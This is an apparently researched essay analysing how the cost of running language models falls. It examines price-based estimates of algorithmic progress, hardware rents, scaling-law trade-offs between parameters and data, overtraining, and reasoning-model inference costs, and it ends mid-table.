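Measuring power use instead of price avoids the problem of markups. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation on about a million real chat messages and reasoning questions. They divided each model's accuracy by the average power the chip drew. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt for the best combination of model and chip rose 5.3-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips.

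Gundlach and colleagues note that the energy figure of 3.1 is close to their own threefold rate, but the match is a coincidence. Their rate is annual, while the energy figure covers two years and reflects only the rise in accuracy, from 23.2 per cent with Mixtral 8x7B to 71.3 per cent with gpt-oss-120b. No model can score above 100 per cent, so the figure could grow by at most another factor of 1.4, even if the energy needed for a given score kept falling for decades.

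The result also depends on whether accuracy is divided by power or by energy. If a chip finishes twice as fast at the same power, accuracy per watt stays the same, but each answer uses half the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule, with a factor of 5.9 from the chips and the same 3.1 from the models. They ran one query at a time, which suits a laptop but not a data centre, where a batch of 64 raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold. A rate comparable with those in the price studies would require fixing the accuracy and measuring the joules needed to reach it.

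### The best models cost more to run

While matching the performance of earlier models got cheaper, the cost of using the best available model rose. Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running three tests on the models that set new records on them. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. These rates are rough because they rest on only seven record-holders for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two tests.

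The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of running the top-scoring model rises, because newer models do much more computation per question. If the first cost falls fivefold in a year and the second triples, the new top-scoring model costs 15 times as much to run as a model that only matches the old record. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Some models now cost thousands of dollars for a single pass through SWE-bench Verified.

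Some of the progress in test scores comes from spending more on each answer. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted the trend in scores over time twice, the second time controlling for the cost of the test. Among models on the price-performance frontier, the log-odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year without that control and by 0.68, about half as fast, with it. A model that scored 50 per cent would reach 79 per cent after a year at the faster rate and 66 per cent at the slower one.

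Holding cost fixed had a smaller effect on other tests, removing about a fifth of the progress on SWE-bench Verified and 15 per cent on the mathematics test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on those tests and that it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. It often raises the cost indirectly, by teaching models to write longer chains of reasoning.

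The GPQA result is a correlation, and it depends on the sample. When the regression included only the seven record-holders, adding cost changed nothing. Seven models are too few to tell whether the extra spending or the passage of time raised the scores.

### How closely prices follow costs

For open-weight models, the threefold rate assumes that the cheapest provider charges roughly what it costs to serve the model. A constant markup wouldn't affect the rate, because it would raise all the prices by the same proportion, but a shrinking markup would make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. By Erdil's figures, one provider's price in 2024 was 1.7 times its estimated cost. If markups of that size had disappeared over the 19 months of the study, this would account for a 1.4-fold fall in price each year, and the algorithmic rate would be 2.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

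Speed also affects price, because a provider can answer faster by using smaller batches, which makes each token more expensive. In an earlier version of their work, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues say they chose the cheapest provider partly to avoid mixing up providers that sell speed with those that sell low prices. A reader objected that even the cheapest providers may set prices with speed in mind. The researchers agreed and said they knew of no data that would settle the matter.

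The choice of models matters more than either objection. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, instead of only those on the price-performance frontier, the cost of a fixed GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. After the hardware adjustment, it rose slightly. They explain this by saying that many developers aim for speed or for abilities the test doesn't measure. This is reasonable, but including only frontier models also builds in some decline. A later model can join that sample only by beating earlier ones on score or price, so even random variation in prices would produce a downward trend. The threefold rate describes the best deals on the market rather than the progress of a typical model.

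The researchers make a small error in adjusting for hardware. They divide by 1.43, but in the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, so they should divide by 1.3. That would raise the GPQA estimate from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold. A larger problem is that they treat the adjustment as exact, so their interval leaves out uncertainty about hardware. The adjustment is also based on a long-run average for chips in general, while decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. If bandwidth per dollar hardly improved during the study period, the algorithmic rate could be closer to the unadjusted 4.6-fold.

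The earlier version offers a partial check on the threefold rate because it needed no hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new models at their mid-2025 prices, when providers could run all of them on the same chips. A regression gave a three- to fourfold fall per year for open models, while following the lowest price within each score band gave about twelvefold. The hardware adjustment therefore probably doesn't explain the threefold rate, but the choice of statistical method can change the estimate by a factor of three or four.

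The earlier version also found that input token prices fell almost twice as fast as output token prices. Users who give a model long documents to summarise have thus gained more than users who ask for long chains of reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress in inference as a fall in the number of operations needed for a task. But their threefold rate includes savings from better batching and from storing weights with fewer bits, which don't change that number. The number of operations per task has therefore probably fallen more slowly than the price.

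Benchmarks also introduce error, because two models with the same score may not be equally useful. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident or tune their models to a well-known test, and Cottier and colleagues think such tuning has become more common since 2024. A small model can then match a large one on the test but not in ordinary use, which makes the price of a given ability seem to fall faster than it did. Gundlach and colleagues tried their earlier method on a scientific coding test and a very hard general exam, and got broadly similar but much noisier results.

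### Newer prices and rising chip rents

Price series that run into 2026 show slower falls, mainly because they don't hold quality fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combines several datasets and finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or just under threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (1.9-fold a year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6-fold a year). Today's economy models are far better than those of 2020, so the fall in price greatly understates what buyers gained.

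Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, similarly compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 in July 2026. The price fell 60-fold, roughly halving each year, although the two models are hardly in the same category.

Comparing Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier, comes closer to holding quality fixed. Luna costs a fifth as much per token. By OpenAI's figures, it did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that involve professional work or acting as an agent. But on a test of finding information in long texts, it scored 41 per cent against GPT-5.5's 82. The price per token of matching GPT-5.5 therefore fell fivefold in eleven weeks for only some tasks. Token prices also don't account for how much each model writes per task.

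Rising chip rents also complicate estimates for 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing used to drop about 30 per cent a year but rose 30 per cent in four months of early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rise in H100 rents at 40 per cent that spring. 정 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, that an hour on an H100 cost $3.28 in September, up 22 per cent in a month, though the chip had been on the market for four years.

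Newer chips are only slightly better value, so they don't make up for this. Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in the same report, about twice as much as an H100, and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. A provider that switched would get only about 16 per cent more bandwidth per dollar.

Higher hardware rents don't affect the published threefold rate, because its data end in November 2025. But extending the method into 2026 with the old hardware adjustment would underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose the price of achieving a fixed score fell 4.6-fold in a year when computing became 30 per cent more expensive. The old adjustment divides this by 1.43, which gives an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold. The actual gain would be 4.6 × 1.3, or about 6-fold, because better methods would also have had to offset the higher rents. If providers pass higher rents on to their customers, prices will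 fall more slowly even if algorithms improve as fast as before.

There is also no single rental price to use as a replacement. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For chips released between 2020 and 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips within each group changed over that time, which may explain some of the increase for the newest. Posted prices can also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100 in mid-October 2026, 29 per cent higher than the transaction price. That gap is about as large as the yearly hardware gain that the adjustment is supposed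 to remove.

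## How a training improvement changes model size and running cost

Researchers have measured training efficiency for longer than running cost, so forecasters often try to estimate running cost from training efficiency. Model size links the two. A dense model needs about 2N FLOP per token to run, where N is its parameter count, so a better training method reduces that number only if it lets the developer use fewer parameters.

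### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts pretraining loss, L, from N and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from limited size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor.
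- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since a developer stops after a finite number of steps on a sample of text.

Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding E gives a total loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would shrink the size term by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens would shrink the data term by 18 per cent.

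Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so 1 per cent more parameters costs as much as 1 per cent more tokens. In a compute-optimal model, both additions lower the loss by the same amount. If one of them helped more, the developer could reach the same loss for less compute by shifting some of the budget towards it. In symbols, the condition is:

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

### Gains in data, in parameters, or in both

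Suppose better filtering makes each token m times as useful. In both formulas, D becomes m × D. A model with the same N as before and D ÷ m tokens reaches the same loss and still meets the condition for compute-optimal training. Training compute therefore falls by a factor of m, but the model is the same size and costs as much to run as before.

If a better network design instead makes each parameter n times as useful, the same substitution applies to N. The new model has 1/n as many parameters as the old one and needs the same number of training tokens, so training and running it each take 1/n as much compute.

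If a method reduces the parameters a model needs by a factor of n and the training data it needs by a factor of m, training compute falls by a factor of m × n and running compute by a factor of n. When the two reductions are equal, a method that cuts training compute by a factor of k cuts running compute by a factor of √k.

A fourfold gain applied to Chinchilla gives these results, all with the same loss:

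| Source of the gain | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| Data only | 70 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| Parameters only | 17.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 35 billion FLOP |
| Split equally | 35 billion | 0.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion FLOP |

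The three improved models take the same compute to train, but the most expensive one to run costs four times as much as the cheapest. All three would therefore score the same on a measure of training efficiency alone.

Chinchilla may not have been exactly compute-optimal. For the same budget, the fitted formula gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, while two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried gave 67 billion and 63 billion. The losses in the table still match, because the substitution works from any starting point.

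### The square-root rule

Forecasters often assume that a gain in training efficiency is split equally between reducing parameters and reducing data. Under this square-root rule, a hundredfold gain in training efficiency means a model of given ability takes a tenth as much compute to run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to scale parameters and data together. A model Z times smaller also needs Z times less data, so training it takes Z² times less compute.

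That argument rests on the unstated assumption that the new method makes both data and parameters more useful. With unchanged methods, a smaller model trained on less data has a higher loss. If the new method improves only parameters, the smaller model needs as many tokens as before to reach the same loss, and training compute falls by a factor of Z instead of Z².

Developers' habits could make the rule hold anyway. If a developer always keeps Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is proportional to N². When training compute falls by some factor, running compute then falls by the square root of that factor, whatever the source of the gain. The extra training compute from keeping the ratio can be small. Suppose Chinchilla was compute-optimal and both exponents are 0.3. After a fourfold gain in data efficiency alone, a developer who kept the ratio would need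 about 38 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss. That model would take 15 per cent more compute to train than the mix of parameters and data that minimises training compute, but 46 per cent less to run.

Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* gives a similar-sounding rule of thumb, that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. For Chinchilla the square root is 770 billion, about five times the 140 billion FLOP it needs per token. But this rule applies across models of different ability, so it doesn't give the change in inference compute when methods improve and ability stays the same.

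The measured rates are too uncertain to test the square-root rule. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the rule predicts that running compute falls 1.7-fold a year, well below the roughly threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices. If it improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the rule predicts a 3.2-fold fall, which is close to the rate inferred from prices.

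### When the rule fails

The square-root rule can fail because the two exponents in the scaling law, α and β, differ. If an improvement shrinks the size term and the data term by the same proportion, it reduces model size as much as moving to a smaller budget with the old methods would. N therefore falls by a factor of k^a, where a = β ÷ (α + β). This factor is the square root of k only if α and β are equal.

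Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for a, so a hundredfold training gain would make the model between 8 and 10 times smaller. That is a minor correction. The older recipe of Kaplan and colleagues called for 5.5 times more parameters and only 1.8 times more data for every tenfold increase in compute. On that recipe, the same gain would make the model 30 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. (The schedule sets how large each adjustment to the weights is as training goes on.)

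The rule also assumes that developers train compute-optimally before and after the improvement. When they don't, it can be far off, as the switch from Gopher to Chinchilla shows. Chinchilla beat Gopher at a quarter of the size, so matching Gopher would have taken an even smaller model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in its preprint that Chinchilla's new balance of parameters and data cut the training compute needed by two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time. The final version lowers this to 1.25-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Under the square-root rule, even a fourfold saving would only halve the running cost, but the actual fall was more than fourfold.

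No single k describes a training gain that grows with scale. In the experiments comparing LSTMs with modern transformers, the training gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. For the same invention, the rule therefore gives running gains of 2.5-fold and 5.1-fold. This exception matters because it was the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

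A steeper curve can also change the best model size. If a new design raised α from 0.3 to 0.4 and left β at 0.3, a would fall from 0.50 to 0.43. With a tenfold larger budget, the best parameter count would then grow by a factor of 2.7, compared with 3.2 for the old design.

Finally, the rule covers only the number of operations, but some improvements make each operation cheaper. If new software doubles the speed at which chips do arithmetic, training costs half as much, and so does running the model wherever arithmetic is the limit. Under the rule, running cost would fall only 1.4-fold. Storing a finished model's weights with fewer bits lowers the cost of running it but not of training it. Forethought expects training and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates overall, because some methods help both equally and the effects of the others partly cancel out.

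In a forum comment, *Appendix*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt relates the two kinds of progress with an exponent, *k*. Improving training efficiency by a factor of *x* is as hard as making a model *xᵏ* times cheaper to run at the same ability and with the same amount of training. The square-root rule corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. Greenblatt guesses 1.25, which would make doubling training efficiency as hard as making a model about 2.4 times cheaper to run, but he finds anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

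In the scaling law, the exponent is 0 if the whole gain is in data and 1 if it is all in parameters. It can't exceed 1 unless either data or parameters become less useful. A value of 1.25 therefore requires some other factor, such as training a small model for longer than is compute-optimal. Greenblatt says that such training drove earlier cuts in running cost, which makes the exponent hard to estimate from the historical record.

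### Trying to separate the two gains in the data

Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress reduced the parameters needed and how much reduced the data needed. In their formula, better methods shrink the size term at a yearly rate p and the data term at a yearly rate q. The parameters needed for a given loss therefore fall at a yearly rate of p ÷ α, and the tokens needed fall at q ÷ β.

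The final version of the paper gives central estimates of −0.001 for p and 0.038 for q, with α at 0.083 and β at 0.030. Taken literally, these estimates mean that each year the number of tokens needed fell about 3.5-fold and the number of parameters needed rose about 1 per cent. Nearly all the progress would then be data-only, and a model of given loss would take no less compute to run than a decade earlier.

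The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The 90 per cent interval for p runs from −0.032 to 0.017. With α at its central value, this means that each year the number of parameters needed could have risen by almost half or fallen by a factor of 1.2. The interval for q, 0.017 to 0.082, excludes zero, but Ho and colleagues consider neither rate significant at the stricter 5 per cent level.

They are more confident about the combined rate. When they refitted the formula to 1,000 random resamples of the data, a high p usually came with a low q, and p + q was positive in 94.9 per cent of the refits. The data therefore give reasonable evidence of progress, but not of where it occurred.

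The paper also divides the improvement between pairs of models into shares using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, for example, larger models account for 63 per cent of the improvement, more data for 30 per cent and more efficient use of data for 7 per cent. Ho and colleagues leave parameter efficiency out of this table because its share is almost always zero. But the shares come from the same central estimates, in which p is close to zero, so the zeros are not separate evidence that parameter efficiency stayed constant.

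A better test compares versions of the formula that allow different kinds of progress. For each version, the researchers fitted it to all but one of the models, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The table gives each version's smallest average squared error.

| Progress that the formula allows | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Separate rates for parameters and data | 0.0468 |
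| Data only | 0.0467 |
| Parameters only | 0.0461 |
| Same proportional cut in both terms | 0.0457 |
| None | 0.0629 |

Leaving out progress altogether makes the predictions clearly worse. The four other versions predict almost equally well, although they have very different implications for running costs. Based on these figures, the cost of running a model with a given loss could have fallen as fast as the cost of training it, or not fallen at all.

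The split also depends on how one counts data. The main analysis uses the size of the training set. When Ho and colleagues instead counted a token each time it was repeated in training, the central estimates implied that the number of tokens needed fell roughly 50-fold a year and the number of parameters needed rose 1.7-fold a year, neither of which is believable as a description of the field.

Even a reliable estimate of data efficiency would combine the effects of better text and better ways of learning from it, because the formula can't separate them. The researchers also excluded distilled and compressed models, because these can have very different balances of parameters and data. Their results therefore don't cover some of the main ways developers have made models smaller. They warn that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match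 much larger ones.

### Why the largest models need not shrink

So far the loss has stayed fixed, but a developer can also keep the training budget and use the gain to build a better model. With equal exponents and Chinchilla as the compute-optimal starting point, a fourfold gain and an unchanged budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP lead to these models:

- data only: 140 billion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens
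- parameters only: 35 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens
- split equally: 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens

All three reach the loss that the old methods would have needed 140 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens and four times the compute to reach. That loss is about 1.89 instead of 1.94, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

With an equal split, the better model is the same size as the old one and costs the same to run. If the gain is all in data, the best model is twice as large and costs twice as much to run, even though training became more efficient. Text is now less of a constraint, so more of the budget should go to parameters. Budgets have also grown. If the developer also uses four times as much compute, all three models double in size.

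Companies use efficiency gains both to lower costs and to add new abilities. Forethought says OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a way to get similar performance at lower cost, while the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a way to get new abilities. It adds that developers are generally much more excited by releases that bring new abilities.

A developer can also divide the gain between a shorter training run and a larger system. In one of Forethought's examples, training efficiency improves 30-fold, and the developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to make the system larger. The system is larger in effective compute, but not necessarily in parameters. The shorter run uses a third of the physical compute. If the gain came equally from parameter efficiency and data efficiency, the new model would have 42 per cent fewer parameters than the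 old one and would be cheaper to run. If the gain came entirely from data efficiency, the new model would have about three times as many parameters and would cost about three times as much to run.

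## Trading training compute against running compute

A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model without inventing anything, by training a model smaller than the compute-optimal one on more text. The smaller model can reach the same loss, but training it takes more compute. Developers call this overtraining, although the extra text still improves the model. A developer can also make the opposite trade, using less compute for training and letting the model write more before it answers.

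### Smaller models, more text

How much overtraining costs depends on the constants in the scaling law, and the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues published are not accurate enough. By their formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could have matched it for 16 per cent *less* training compute, which their other two methods contradict. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They traced the discrepancy to rounded constants and to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Their version is:

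L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

In this version, Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal. Halving the number of parameters raises the size term from 0.081 to 0.104. To keep the loss at 1.974, the data term must fall from 0.075 to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as many training tokens. Training then takes 1.3 times as much compute (0.5 × 2.6). The table gives the results for other model sizes at the same loss.

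| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 140 billion FLOP |
| 49 billion | 2.1 trillion | 44 | 1.07 | 98 billion FLOP |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 70 billion FLOP |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 35 billion FLOP |
| 12 billion | 1,300 trillion | 108,000 | about 160 | 24 billion FLOP |

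A model 30 per cent smaller takes only 7 per cent more compute to train, but the extra compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. At 10.7 billion parameters, the loss term for model size alone equals all of Chinchilla's loss above the irreducible level, so no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla. Overtraining can therefore reduce the compute needed to run a model of Chinchilla's quality by at most 6.5-fold.

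### Planning for demand

Extra training reduces total compute only if people use the model enough. The half-size model takes an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and saves 70 billion FLOP on every token it processes afterwards. The savings match the extra training compute after 2.5 trillion tokens, or 25 days for a service that handles 100 billion tokens a day.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a general rule. Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss instead and looked for the model that minimises training and running compute together:

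total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed over the model's lifetime)

With the refitted constants, a half-size Chinchilla is the best choice if the developer expects about 9 trillion tokens of use, and a quarter-size one is best at about 360 trillion. Sardana and colleagues used the original constants and also favoured smaller models. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 per cent of the total compute. The method requires a forecast of demand before training starts. It also assumes that model size doesn't affect demand, although small models answer faster and may attract more users.

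Measuring cost in money instead of FLOP strengthens the case for small models, because chips are used less efficiently when generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 per cent utilisation in training and 1 per cent in generation. At a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 per cent more compute than the model that needs the least, but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one. A utilisation of 1 per cent is very low for a busy service with large batches, so the real difference in cost is probably smaller.

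It was unclear whether small models would keep learning for that long. Hoffmann and colleagues had almost no runs above 100 tokens per parameter, and one researcher had proposed that a model below roughly 30 per cent of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, however much text it was trained on. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling throughout the range they tested, which extended to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. Average scores on a broad set of tests rose as loss fell.

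It fell more slowly than expected, though. When the researchers fitted the scaling law only to runs with ordinary amounts of text, it overestimated the benefit of very long training. The estimate that halving Chinchilla's size takes 1.3 times the training compute is therefore fairly safe, since the smaller model needs only 104 tokens per parameter, but the estimate of 5.2 times for quartering it is probably too low. The formula may also be inaccurate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one, which had less than half the error of Chinchilla's when predicting the effect of more data on one collection of training runs.

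### How much overtraining has contributed

Developers have widely adopted overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. Epoch AI lists 7 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, five times as many as for Chinchilla, which is about the same size. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

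According to the refitted law, a model trained at 20 times Chinchilla's ratio needs a third of the parameters and 2.2 times the training compute to reach the same loss. Growing 3.1-fold a year, the ratio takes a little over two and a half years to rise that far, so overtraining would have cut running compute roughly 1.5-fold a year. That is a substantial part of the threefold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices, but well short of all of it.

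Even 1.5-fold may be too high, because the compute-optimal ratio isn't always 20 tokens per parameter. A forum comment on *On AI scaling* puts the optimum at 37 for Llama 3 405B, and three to six times higher for mixtures of experts that leave 87 to 97 per cent of the network idle. Some models that look overtrained by Chinchilla's standard may therefore be close to their own optimum.

Overtraining also can't continue at this rate. Each further tripling of the ratio shrinks the model by less than the last. The whole 6.5-fold saving available at Chinchilla's loss equals less than two years of a threefold yearly fall.

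### Reasoning as a substitute for training

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if it answers immediately, it does no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and use each step as input to the next.

Reinforcement learning trains models to do this well. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Attempts that contain intermediate steps, corrections of mistakes and retries succeed more often, so the model learns to write long chains of reasoning. The number of parameters stays the same, so an answer 30 times as long takes at least 30 times as much running compute.

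In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from reasoning. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. They then divided that figure by the compute used to train the base model. By this measure, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a range of 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold.

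Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute of these models. The main increase was in the compute needed to run them, because their outputs were longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outputs were two to three times as long as its predecessor's even with "extended thinking" switched off, and switching it on multiplied their length by another 10 to 20.

The tenfold estimate is uncertain, partly because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the newer Claude is just the older one with reasoning training. It also applies mainly to mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no gain, and reasoning did little to improve creative writing or guesses about where a photograph was taken.

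Ho and Berg attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) used the same data but allowed for the fact that the newer model, a reasoning model, wrote longer answers even with extended thinking off. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. On a set of competition problems, the newer model's best score was 34 percentage points higher than the older model's. At equal length it would have been only 6 points higher, so longer answers accounted for the other 28 points, or 82 per cent of the gain. The share was 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a mock AIME.

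Most of the gain came from using more tokens on every question, but the training made this possible. Without it, the older model had no reliable way to use 30 times as many tokens.

### Reading charts of reasoning performance

Companies usually present reasoning models in charts that plot scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress but means the compute grows exponentially with the score. Running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer produces similar lines.

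Ord's main example is OpenAI's chart for o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The best version of o3 scored 88 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for o1 a few months earlier, but it used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. No two points on the chart had the same cost, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles, so nobody could tell how much better o3 was for the same money. If better algorithms and chips together cut the cost of a given result by a factor of four each year, closing the thousandfold gap would take about five years. Ord concludes that OpenAI had demonstrated this level of performance well before it would become affordable.

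Ord would find an advance convincing if it made the line steeper or raised the ceiling, and calls lowering the cost of every score by a constant factor "not bad". For running costs, however, that constant factor is what matters. METR (2026) defines the cost of a fixed score as the least spending at which a model reaches it. If every score gets cheaper by the same proportion, the curve shifts left on the logarithmic chart, and the size of the shift measures the gain in inference efficiency.

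In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that OpenAI's models typically improved from 20 to 80 per cent on AIME when they used 100 times more compute per answer. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning improved their scores only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore improves scores about as much as using three times more tokens per answer. This fits o3, which had about ten times the reinforcement learning of o1 and needed about a third of the tokens to match it.

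Scaling up reinforcement learning also uses more training compute to reduce running compute, but by Ord's figures the trade worsens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. If reinforcement learning used 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9 per cent and cut the tokens per task threefold. By Ord's reading of a company chart, xAI's Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same threefold cut. Ord therefore expects future gains from this kind of training to come mostly from longer answers, which take more compute on every use.

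### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes that the cost is lasting. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

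Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about one and a half to two years. Part of the saving comes from smaller models and cheaper chips, and part from more concise reasoning, which Anthropic achieved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI thinks this decline could slow because very small models may never manage long and varied tasks. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of small models trained on the output of larger ones.

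The reply also casts doubt on the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read off charts. A better training method can change the slope. In one experiment at much smaller scale, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one. The comparison of o1 with o3 is biased in the opposite direction because it includes every other improvement OpenAI made between the two models. Ord himself had warned that such comparisons make reinforcement learning look better than it is.

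Ord and Epoch AI mostly address different questions, since Ord looks at the cost of the best available results and Epoch AI at the cost of achieving a fixed result. But Epoch AI's findings are evidence against using today's cost of a reasoning task to predict its cost in two years.

### Measured exchange rates

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI measured how far developers could trade training compute for running compute without changing performance. They counted a trade only while saving 1 per cent on one side required an increase of less than about 6 per cent on the other. The table converts their results from powers of ten.

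| Method and where they measured it | Range in training compute | Range in running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (language) | 16-fold | 5-fold |
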